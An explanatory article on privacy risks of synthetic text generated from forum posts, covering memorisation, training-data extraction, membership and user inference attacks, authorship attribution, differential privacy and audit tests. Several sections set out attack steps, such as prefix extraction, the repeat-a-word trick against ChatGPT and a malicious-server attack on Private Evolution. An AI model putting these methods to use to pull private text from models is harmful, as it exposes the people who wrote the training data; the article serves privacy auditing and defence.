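# Memorisation and authorship attribution: testing synthetic text made from people's writing before release

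## How people's writing enters a model and comes out as synthetic text

Synthetic text is writing that a generative model produces to stand in for people's real writing. Organisations use it when they want to share the content of a collection of posts, messages or reviews but cannot release the collection itself. Synthetic text can still expose the people who wrote the originals. The model may repeat what someone wrote (memorisation), or its output may keep enough of a person's style and subject matter to show who wrote the original (authorship attribution).

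In an invented example, people with a chronic illness compare treatments on a forum, and a university team wants to study how they talk about side effects. The forum's operator would like to help, but its terms promise that nobody will republish posts in bulk. Some members have deleted posts that survive in the backups, and many have written things about their health that their employers don't know. So the operator plans to have a model write 50,000 posts that resemble the members' real ones (the source text), and to publish the new posts instead.

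Removing names from real posts would take less work than generating synthetic ones, but outsiders can link "anonymous" records to other sources and put the names back. This is one reason why *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of private synthetic data, describes de-identification as increasingly inadequate. Synthetic posts ideally contain no real records, but the survey warns of a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature. A model can reproduce a deleted post as easily as any other post it learnt from, so the operator needs to check the synthetic text before release.

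### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". A separate sampling step then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Most sampling methods involve chance, so the same prompt can produce different text each time.

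The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

The training program runs real text through the model, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to raise that probability. Over a very large amount of text, the model picks up the grammar, facts and turns of phrase that many writers share. But the basic procedure doesn't separate what many posts have in common from what is peculiar to one, so it also raises the probability of an odd sentence that a single member wrote once.

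Small changes in the probability of each token can greatly change the probability of a whole sentence. Suppose a sentence in one member's post is 20 tokens long, and someone gives the model the words that led up to it. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the chance that it produces the whole sentence is about one in a million. If training raises each token's probability to 0.95, the chance is about 36%.

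### Four routes from source text to synthetic text

**Pretraining** is the first and largest round of training, and its data often includes text from the open web. If the illness forum is public, the model that the operator plans to use may already have been trained on its posts. The operator cannot control this and usually has no list of the training data.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller collection of text. Here the operator would train the model on the forum's own archive, including its private sections, and then sample as many new posts as the researchers want. Training adjusts the model's parameters in response to every post in the archive, so no synthetic post comes from just one original post.

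**Prompting with examples** does not change the model's parameters. The operator puts a few real posts into the prompt and asks for more like them. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a request for similar documents "with different tones and styles". The model can copy directly from the posts because they are in its input while it writes.

**Record-by-record rewriting** asks the model to put one post at a time into other words. Fifty thousand posts produce fifty thousand rewrites, each based on exactly one original. The details of each case can survive, which is good for research. But a rewrite could also help identify the writer if it keeps an unusual pair of drugs, the week of an operation or a habit of opening every sentence with "so".

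One way to try to avoid these problems is to describe the forum to a general-purpose model without showing it any posts. Ponomareva and colleagues class this among the methods that don't directly use real data, and they note that high-quality output may be very hard to get this way and that even judging the quality can be hard. If the forum is public, the model may also use its posts indirectly, since it may have seen them in pretraining.

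### What chatbot providers do with conversations

Chatbot conversations are another large body of source text. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that many AI tools by default collect data on how people use them and use it to improve the product. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports a study of privacy policies which found that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models. If the forum's operator pastes members' posts into a consumer chatbot for rewriting, the posts go to a company that may train on them.

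The companies' own pages differ more in wording than in effect. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex unless they opt out. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, revised in October 2026, chats can train Google's generative models while the "Keep activity" setting is on. Microsoft lets people who use Copilot with a personal account opt out, and xAI (2025) offered the same for its chatbot Grok in an FAQ dated May 2025. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks users of its chatbot Claude whether to allow training, either at sign-up or in a pop-up window, and presents this as giving them a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, interpreted the same change as a move from opt-in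 to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user switches it off.

Meta also trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's exchanges with its AI features, and it acknowledges that the data may include names and other details. People in the EU can object to the use of their public data, as Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced.

Opting out of training has limits. At OpenAI and Microsoft, it applies only to future conversations, so it doesn't remove the influence of earlier ones from models already trained on them. At OpenAI, clicking thumbs-down can make the entire conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with feedback, and keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. According to its notice, Gemini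 settings also don't control the processing of chats into anonymised data for improving its services. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has opted out. By contrast, OpenAI, Google and xAI exclude temporary or "incognito" chats from training, and Anthropic doesn't use them to improve Claude, according to *Is my data used for model training?*

Before using a conversation, several providers unlink it from the user's account. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes removing the user ID, such as an email address, and filtering or obscuring sensitive data. These steps leave the person's writing style unchanged, and much of what follows concerns how far that style can identify them.

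Business services have different terms. OpenAI does not by default train on data sent through its business products or its API (the interface through which other software calls the model), Anthropic left its commercial services and API out of the 2025 change, and xAI does not use business customers' content to improve its models. An operator who wants a provider's model to rewrite posts should use a business service. This keeps the posts out of the provider's next model but does not affect what appears in the synthetic posts.

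### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that particular piece. The model regurgitates the data when it outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. If the user set out to get the copy, this is also extraction. Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, while regurgitation and extraction happen when the model generates text.

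Cooper and Grimmelmann's main example is a lawsuit in which the *New York Times* showed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, continuing one of its articles on New York's taxi trade for several paragraphs with only scattered differences. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had misused the product. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that prompting can extract the article only because training put it in the model. The dispute over prompts matters much less for a synthetic dataset, because the operator does the prompting, with no ill intent. If the model reproduces a member's post, the post goes into the published file, where readers can find it without prompting the model.

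A model's parameters can encode a post well enough to reproduce it, which is all the definition of memorisation requires. Some providers' descriptions seem to rule this out. Anthropic writes that models do not store text like a database and do not draw on the original training data once training is over, and xAI writes much the same of Grok. This is a fair description of how the models work, since they don't look up old posts in a file, but it is compatible with memorisation.

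Cooper and Grimmelmann limit memorisation to near-exact copying, though they mention that a model could, in a looser sense, memorise a writer's style. They show an AI-made picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, and count it as generalisation because no such picture was in the training data, even though anyone would recognise the character. Similarly, a synthetic post could sound exactly like one of the forum's regulars without containing any sentence that the regular wrote. A search for copies would miss that post.

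Testers cannot read memorised text directly from a model's parameters, so they usually measure the probability the model gives to a passage. Memorisation shows when a model gives a training passage a higher probability than the passage's predictability can explain. High probability alone is not evidence, because any competent model rates a common phrase such as "thanks in advance" as likely. Copying from a prompt needs separate attention, because a model can repeat a post in its prompt without having trained on it.

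### Membership inference and how to score it

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. On the illness forum, a correct answer can do harm even if no text is copied, because it shows that the record's author posted there. An attack typically scores each record, for instance by the probability the model assigns to it, and classifies high-scoring records as members. To measure how well an attack works, the operator needs to test it on posts that were used in training and on comparable real posts that were held out.

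Suppose the operator tries an attack on eight posts. The four members score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the four non-members score 8, 5, 2 and 1. The attack flags the three posts that score 7 or more, and two of them are members.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are members | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of members that the attack flags | 2 of 4, or 50% |
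| False-positive rate | Share of non-members that the attack flags | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| AUC | Chance that a random member outscores a random non-member | 12 of 16 pairs, or 0.75 |

The first three depend on the threshold the attacker chooses. AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Precision also depends on how common members are. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the same attack on a group of 100 members and 10,000 non-members would flag 50 people correctly and 2,500 wrongly, so its precision would drop to 2%. An attacker who wants to be sure that a particular person is a member therefore needs a very low false-positive rate.

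AUC can also make a leak look harmless. If an attack identifies 20 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at the rest, its AUC is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, even though 20 people are exposed. A report should therefore give recall at a very low false-positive rate as well as AUC.

### Differential privacy and the meaning of ε

Scores like these describe the attacks that someone thought to try. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Its promise, as Ponomareva and colleagues put it in words, is that the outcome should be roughly the same whether or not any one individual's data went in. The formula makes "roughly" exact. Let M be the whole procedure that turns source text into synthetic text, and let D and D′ be two source collections that differ only in one record. Then for every set S of possible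 outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) caps how far one record can shift the odds of any result. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference at all, and the output is useless because it cannot depend on the data. At ε = 1 the record can make a given output at most 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 almost 3,000 times.

ε also limits what an attacker can conclude. Say the attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a certain post was used and that it wasn't, and then sees the synthetic dataset. Write p for the probability of that dataset with the post and q for its probability without. By Bayes' rule the attacker's certainty that the post was used becomes p/(p + q). Since p is at most e^ε times q, this can never exceed

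e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and 99.97% at ε = 8. These are ceilings, and a real attack may get nowhere near them. Someone who starts with less suspicion also ends with less: from a prior of 1%, the ceiling at ε = 1 is 2.7%.

Practical training methods cap each record's effect on the parameters and add random noise. They mostly satisfy a slightly weaker version of the formula, which adds a very small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side so that the limit can fail for some very unlikely outputs.

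The protection a value of ε gives depends on what counts as a record. If D and D′ differ in a single post, the guarantee protects single posts, and the limits add up across posts by the same person. A member with 300 posts and ε = 1 for each has a guarantee of only ε = 300 for the whole account, which is practically no protection. To protect members, the operator has to define D and D′ as collections that differ by everything one member wrote, and meet the limit under that definition.

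## Copied text, use in training and recognisable style as three separate risks

The evidence for memorisation is a passage that overlaps with the source text. Authorship attribution links a text to a person because it resembles their other writing. User inference also concerns a person, but it tries to find out whether a model trained on anything they wrote, using the probabilities the model gives to their writing.

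### A copied number and a familiar voice

Suppose one of the 50,000 synthetic posts contains the sentence "You can reach me on 020 7946 0182", and the number belongs to a member who once posted it. Anyone who reads the synthetic post could then call that member. Searching the source text for the number would reveal the copying. Comparing the sentence with the member's other writing would not, because thousands of people would use the same words to give their own number.

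Another member writes about her health in mock military dispatches, never uses capital letters and uses semicolons instead of full stops. The model produces a new dispatch in the same style about a drug she has never taken. It shares only stock phrases such as "side effects" with the archive, so the search for copies finds no problem, but her friends recognise her immediately and may believe she takes the drug.

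### Who could mount each attack

| What the attacker wants to know | Access to the model | Other material | Who might try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a released post contain a copied passage? | Not needed | The original, or an outside check such as dialling a number | Any reader |
| Can the model be made to output a memorised passage? | Needed, to prompt it | The words that led up to the passage help | Anyone who can use the model |
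| Was this particular post in the training data? | Needed, usually with probabilities | The post itself, and often a reference model | Someone who kept a copy of the post |
| Was anything by this person in the training data? | Needed, usually with probabilities | Other writing by the person and a reference model | An employer with the person's emails |
| Who wrote the source of this synthetic post? | Not needed | Other writing by each candidate author | An employer, a former partner, a journalist |

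If the operator publishes the posts but keeps the model private, outsiders lose the most direct way to extract passages or test for membership, though some attacks look for signs of membership in synthetic text alone. Keeping the model private does not protect against attribution. An employer who suspects that one of 50 staff members is on the forum has years of email from all of them and can compare it with the released file. The attacker can also examine several posts from one account together, which *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) addresses.

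### How user inference works

Membership in the training data has no fixed unit when the data is text. As *EL-MIA* (2025) points out, researchers have tested for sequences of a few hundred tokens, for entire books and for whole datasets. For a forum, the natural unit is often the person. An attacker who wants to know whether an employee has the illness doesn't care which of the employee's posts were used to train the model.

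Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, developed the first effective attack of this sort on large language models. It works on a model that someone has fine-tuned on many people's writing, and it has four steps:

1. Collect some texts by the person. They can be fresh samples, meaning texts that were not in the training data.
2. Look up the probability of each text under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model that did not have the person's data in its fine-tuning. The original pretrained model will do.
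3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.
4. Average the results, and conclude that the person's writing was in the training data if the average exceeds a threshold.

For m texts, the score is

score = (1/m) × Σ log [ P_fine-tuned(text i) / P_reference(text i) ]

The reference model corrects for how predictable each text is, since an unusual message can get a low probability even from a model that was trained on it. In a made-up example, the attacker has three of the employee's emails, with log ratios of 3, 1 and −1, which average 1. If people known to be outside the data score between −0.5 and 0.4, the attacker has reason to think that the employee was in the data, even though the third email alone would suggest otherwise.

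Fresh samples work because fine-tuning teaches the model something about the people as well as their texts. Kandpal and colleagues analyse an idealised case where the fine-tuned model has learnt the exact mixture of everybody's writing, and the reference model the same mixture without this person. If the person wrote a share α of the data, the ratio for a text is then

(1 − α) + α × P(text | this person) / P(text | everyone else)

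If α is 1%, a text that is 1,000 times more likely to come from this person than from the others has a ratio of about 11, which stands out. A text that is only twice as likely has a ratio of 1.01. So the attack should work best on people who contributed a lot and whose writing is unlike everyone else's.

### What Kandpal and colleagues found

The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of small models from 2021, fine-tuned on three collections. Some people's writing went into the fine-tuning and other people's stayed out, and for each person the researchers reserved a tenth of the texts for the attacker. With the 125-million-parameter model, the results were:

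| Source text | "Users" | Median texts per user | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 5,194 accounts | 144 | 0.56 |
| CC News articles | 2,839 websites | 87 | 0.66 |
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 279 | 0.88 |

The Enron senders were the most exposed, as the idealised analysis predicts. There were few of them, so each contributed a large share of the data, and their emails contained names and signatures. One email per sender was enough for an AUC of 0.73. The full attack reached an AUC of 0.88, but it caught only 4.4% of the senders in the training data at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 27.9% at 5%. These percentages are based on a handful of people, but they show that an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean an attacker can confidently pick out most individuals.

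Repeating a short phrase increased the risk. When the researchers created artificial users by inserting the same 10-token string into every comment by a real Reddit user, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A forum member who signs every post with the same motto would be similarly exposed. Model size made almost no difference on the news articles, where a model ten times as large had an AUC of about 0.65.

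Several common precautions did little. Stopping the fine-tuning early failed because the attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training on CC News and 18% on Reddit. Gradient clipping, which caps how much an example or a batch can change the parameters in one step, had no effect without added noise. Removing duplicate articles from CC News lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59, but the Reddit and Enron attacks worked on data that had no duplicates.

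Limiting each person's contribution was more effective. For artificial users in CC News, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 articles each to almost chance with five. Such a cap is practical only if enough people contribute. On a forum where 30 regulars write most of the posts, it would discard most of the archive.

Differential privacy for single records, tested on the Enron emails, lowered the attack's AUC from 0.88 to 0.68 at ε = 32 and 0.65 at ε = 2. Most of the drop came at ε = 32, which guarantees practically no privacy. The AUC probably fell because the model learned less from the noisy training, since ordinary training reached a better fit within a third of one pass through the data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified no fewer people than before. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that protecting people requires differential privacy that covers everything a person wrote,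 which did not scale to large language models at the time.

The risk may be higher than measured, because GPT-Neo's pretraining data already contained part of each of the three collections. That probably narrowed the gap between people inside and outside the fine-tuning data.

### Why one post is harder to detect than one person

Attacks that test whether a single record was in the training data have had mixed results on large models. Some studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they took their members from before a model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it, so an attack could do well by telling old text from new.

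In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) removed this flaw and used one of the strongest known attacks. For each attack, they typically trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. About half the models had therefore trained on any given text, and comparing them with the rest showed how training on a text changes a model's fit to it. The whole study required training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which few attackers could do.

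For models trained for a single pass over an appropriately sized dataset, the AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70. Larger models were not consistently more exposed, as a model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC and one with 489 million had the lowest. Repeated training on the same data had a larger effect, raising the AUC of a 140-million-parameter model from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

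The low figures therefore offer limited reassurance to an operator who fine-tunes on a forum archive. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes membership inference as markedly more effective against fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and the model often trains on them several times.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the texts that their attack had detected. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to generate the next 50. Even the easiest training text to extract would take roughly 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attack can therefore detect that a model trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to repeat it.

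A person's texts are much easier to detect together than individually. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the late "mid-training" stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Their reference was the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents, and was a better reference than any real attacker would have.

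For a previously unseen document that the model encountered once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging the scores of 10 documents raised the AUC to 0.949, and averaging 20 raised it to 0.990. Accusing an account whenever any one of its 20 documents crossed the 1% threshold would be less accurate. If the documents behaved independently, this would catch about 54% of the accounts in the data and wrongly accuse about 18% of the others.

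The documents in these pools came from different authors and had been in the training data, so the figures don't apply directly to new samples from one person. But they help explain how user inference can succeed when each text gives only a weak signal.

Forum posts may also be easier to detect individually than the overall 3.8% suggests. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, they caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, against 5.5% of scientific papers from the arXiv repository. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores varied less. They became harder to detect after the model was trained further to act as an assistant, with the AUC for StackExchange posts falling from 0.96 to 0.75.

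The choice of comparison texts can produce false accusations. Inserting arXiv papers also raised the probability of other arXiv papers that the model had never seen, and this effect was larger than the effect of membership. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A patient who writes about the illness on a private blob could similarly appear to be a forum member if the tester compares the blog with writing by healthy people. The comparison texts must come from people who write about the illness and were not in the data.

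### User-level attacks since 2024

Even two random samples of one person's writing may differ too much for a fair comparison. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 blog posts by a single author and fine-tuned a model on 450 of them. They then applied a standard test for whether a model was trained on a set of texts, using some of the author's unused posts as the control. The test wrongly identified other unused posts as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or less, because the author's topics varied from post to post.

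Zhao and colleagues replaced the control with synthetic text. They trained a generator on snippets of the author's posts, then gave it the beginnings of other snippets and had it write new endings. One classifier tried to tell real endings from synthetic ones by their wording alone, while a second could also use the suspect model's scores. If the second did significantly better, the scores contained evidence of training. The p-value was 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for posts outside it, so the false positive disappeared. The test is narrower than user inference, since it can find no evidence of training on a set of posts even when the model trained on other posts by the same author.

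All these attacks need the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal. In 2024 Kandpal and colleagues considered user inference without these probabilities an open problem. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) use only generated answers, but they test the slightly different question of whether the training data contained information about a person, whoever wrote it. They give the model a few facts about the person, ask it questions modelled on police and intelligence interviews, and measure how closely the answers agree in meaning. The AUC for people reached 0.97, although the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate depended heavily on the model. Their attack could work on someone who wrote none of the training data, and it might miss a prolific forum user whose pseudonymous posts contain no facts an outsider could ask about.

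Some methods of making synthetic text now offer the person-level differential privacy that Kandpal and colleagues had called for. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) attacked one of these methods, Private Evolution. A server sends out a list of candidate texts, each user's device votes for those closest to the user's own writing, and the server sees only the totals, with noise added. The attacker runs the server and slips in candidates that a particular user's device is likely to vote for. The guarantee allowed a leak of up to ε = 1.695 per person. On real people's writing, the best attack demonstrated a leak of 0.56 for reviews and 0.68 for tweets. With artificial users whose records were random strings, the figure rose to about 1.1. Ordinary users were harder to detect than the guarantee allows for, at least with the eight attacks tried.

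### One member with 20 posts

Suppose a member called Ruth wrote 20 of the 40,000 posts in the forum's archive and also writes on a gardening site under her own name. The operator fine-tunes a model on the archive, generates the synthetic posts and runs all three checks.

Of the three checks, only the search for copies finds a problem, which is that the synthetic posts contain Ruth's sentence with her phone number. For user inference, the tester scores ten of her gardening posts and compares the average with the scores of gardeners who never joined the forum. Ruth wrote only 0.05% of the archive. By the idealised formula, a text that is ten times likelier to come from her than from other members has a ratio of 1.0045, so her score can't be told apart from those of the non-members. The memorised phone number doesn't raise her score, because none of the ten posts contains it. For attribution,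 the tester compares the synthetic posts with writing by Ruth and 49 other candidates, and finds nothing that links the posts to Ruth.

The operator could instead rewrite the archive post by post, using a model that never trained on the forum. The rewrites drop the number and share no long run of words with the originals. User inference also correctly finds nothing, because the model never trained on anything Ruth wrote. But most of the 20 rewrites of her posts keep her dry asides and her habit of putting every dose in brackets. When the tester compares all 20 as a group with the gardening posts, Ruth ranks first among the 50 candidates.

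User inference can also be the only check that fails. Suppose the operator fine-tunes the model on many passes through a private section of 400 posts, 20 of which (5%) are Ruth's. A gardening post that is 100 times likelier to come from her than from the others now has a ratio of about 6, and her average stands out. The operator removes every synthetic post that resembles an original and rewrites the rest in a uniform, neutral style, so the released file contains neither her wording nor her style. If the operator later gives the model to another research team, anyone there who knows Ruth's gardening posts can work out that she wrote in a private forum for people with the illness.

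## Testing whether a model has memorised a passage

An auditor with access to the fine-tuned model can look for memorised passages before anyone generates synthetic posts. Usually, the auditor gives the model the first part of a real post and checks whether its output matches the rest. The output can also match because the rest was easy to guess, so the auditor needs to run the same test on comparable posts that the model never trained on.

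### Early demonstrations

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues showed that a language model can memorise rare secrets in its training text, such as credit card numbers, and that an attacker can extract them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing names and phone numbers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output training text instead.

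Later attacks recovered much more text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers could, in some cases, reconstruct copyrighted books almost completely from models with public parameters. Much of the current research is about what counts as proof of memorisation and how likely a model is to output a memorised passage.

### Why models memorise some passages and not others

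The best evidence concerns how often a text is repeated in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) pretrained pairs of models on the same web text, but added book passages, biographies and chats to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random which texts to insert and how many times (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so they could attribute any difference between the models to the insertions. When a biography was inserted 16 times, an attacker who already knew most of the person's details could almost always get a missing one from an 8-billion-parameter model.

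The size of the whole dataset also affects memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the model memorised them less well. The copies don't need to be identical. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", which challenges the view that only exact duplicates cause memorisation. Counting only identical posts may therefore understate the risk to a member who describes her diagnosis in ten slightly different posts.

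The evidence on whether models memorise text that appears only once is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to study training, cites experiments in which models memorised text only when it was repeated. Apparent exceptions were often templates or common patterns that the model could rebuild. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined text that an open model called Comma generated without a prompt. Among outputs with a copied run of at least 50 tokens, 18% had a run whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the training data. That count covers only exact matches, so these passages may also have had near-copies in the data, and the two findings may be compatible. On the forum, a model could rebuild "I was diagnosed last spring and my doctor started me on" from other people's posts, but it couldn't rebuild a phone number that one member posted once.

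Models also forget text from early in training. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace in the final model, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. This raises the risk of extraction for the forum's members, because fine-tuning comes last.

Larger models memorise more. The 8-billion-parameter models in *Hubble* needed fewer copies of a passage to memorise it than the 1-billion-parameter models did. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found the same pattern with models of 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, though exact extraction from the smaller model was too rare for a stable comparison. In one of that paper's examples, a model trained on 128 repetitions of a book excerpt had a 71% chance of continuing a 100-token prefix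 with the exact next 32 tokens.

How much memorised text an auditor finds depends partly on the prompt. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) that longer prefixes extract more. Earlier work cited in *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, found that recall is strongest when the prefix comes at the very start of the model's input. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) proposes scoring the same passage alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. An auditor could do the same with forum posts.

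Unusual content may be at greater risk of detection but lower risk of word-for-word reproduction. Kandpal and colleagues found that people with distinctive writing are easier to detect, while the survey *Beyond the Black Box* reports a study in which models memorised simpler, more predictable text more easily. Both findings can hold because detection requires only a measurable rise in probability, while word-for-word reproduction requires high probability at almost every token. If a model does reproduce an odd sentence in full, coincidence is an unlikely explanation and readers may recognise the writer.

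None of these studies measured how many passes of fine-tuning it takes to memorise a forum post. Wei and colleagues note that memorisation develops differently in fine-tuning and pretraining, so their counts don't carry over directly. Still, a rough comparison gives reason for concern about fine-tuning. Their inserted texts averaged about 100 tokens, so 256 copies made up about one part in 4 million of the smaller dataset. A single average post makes up one part in 40,000 of the forum's archive, a share 100 times larger. Each further pass repeats every post, and Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes made training texts much easier to detect. The auditor should therefore test the fine-tuned model itself, ideally after each pass.

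### The prefix test and its probabilistic form

Researchers commonly take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), let it generate 50 more, and compare these with the real continuation (the target). In the simplest version, the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and the result for each passage is a yes or no on whether the output matches the target.

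Greedy decoding tests only one continuation, whereas an operator who generates synthetic posts usually samples at random. In *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction* (2025), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore proposed computing the probability that the model generates the target when given the prefix. This is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the prefix and the target tokens before it.

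The auditor runs the real passage through the model once and records the probability of each token in it, without generating any text. The calculation has to use the same sampling settings as the generator. Many studies use "top-40" sampling, which limits each choice to the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because over 50 tokens it requires an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.87 per token. A passage with three tokens at 0.1 would only just qualify even if the other 47 each had a probability of 1.

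### Why exact matching undercounts

Exact matching misses a copy with one changed comma. In an example from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, the model Llama 1 13B receives 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby*. It has a probability of 0.143 of continuing with the exact text, or about one time in seven. Greedy decoding misses this, because a slightly different continuation has a probability of 0.148. A third version, also nearly identical to the original, has a probability of 0.067. Any of the three would expose the passage, so the risk is at least

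0.148 + 0.143 + 0.067 = 0.358

The researchers count a passage as "nearly identical" if it is within five edits of the original, each inserting, deleting or replacing one token. They cannot add up the probabilities of all such variants, because even two replacements in a 50-token passage allow more than a trillion possibilities. Estimating a small risk reliably by sampling could take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

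Their solution is a form of beam search. At each token, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each in up to 40 ways, and again keeps the best 20. At the last token, it keeps all the results, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the target. The total is a lower limit on the true risk because the search can miss some variants. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, it raised the lower limit from 0.358 to 0.716.

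The choice of method changes the results for whole collections too. For OLMo 2 32B, greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages exactly, while the search for near-copies found 2.57% extractable. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as extractable only when near-copies were included, and the model had zero probability of reproducing 1,289 of these exactly. In one case, the model had a 78% chance of producing a version that differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash. Forum posts are full of typing errors and irregular spacing, which a model may correct, so an auditor who accepts only exact matches could miss many copied posts.

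### Why a match may not show memorisation

The prefix test can also find memorisation where there is none. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately absurd test. They put passages in the prompt and asked an instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat them word for word, so the model only had to copy the text. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never trained on.

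Researchers have made less obvious versions of this mistake. One published method searches for an artificial prompt that makes the model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a slightly adapted version and found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model they used, Llama 2 13B, was trained.

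Predictable text causes the same problem in the ordinary prefix test. Suppose a forum post begins "I've been on this drug for two weeks and the nausea is awful. Has anyone", and the model continues with "else had this problem?". The real post may well have continued the same way, but so did many others. The short match is no evidence that the model memorised this post.

### Comparing training posts with posts the model never saw

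Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues separate memorisation from predictability with a matched comparison. The auditor scores the posts under test (the candidates) and a group of controls, which are comparable posts that were not in the training data. The model cannot have memorised the controls, so their scores show what predictability alone can produce.

The comparison becomes a conformal test, a statistical test based on ranking, when the auditor takes these steps:

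1. Choose the scoring method and an acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any scores.
2. Select N controls by the same rule as the candidates, so that they have the same source, format and length.
3. Score candidates and controls with the same model, prefix length and sampling settings.
4. Compute a p-value for each candidate.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

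and the auditor concludes that the model memorised the candidate if p is no greater than the chosen false-positive rate.

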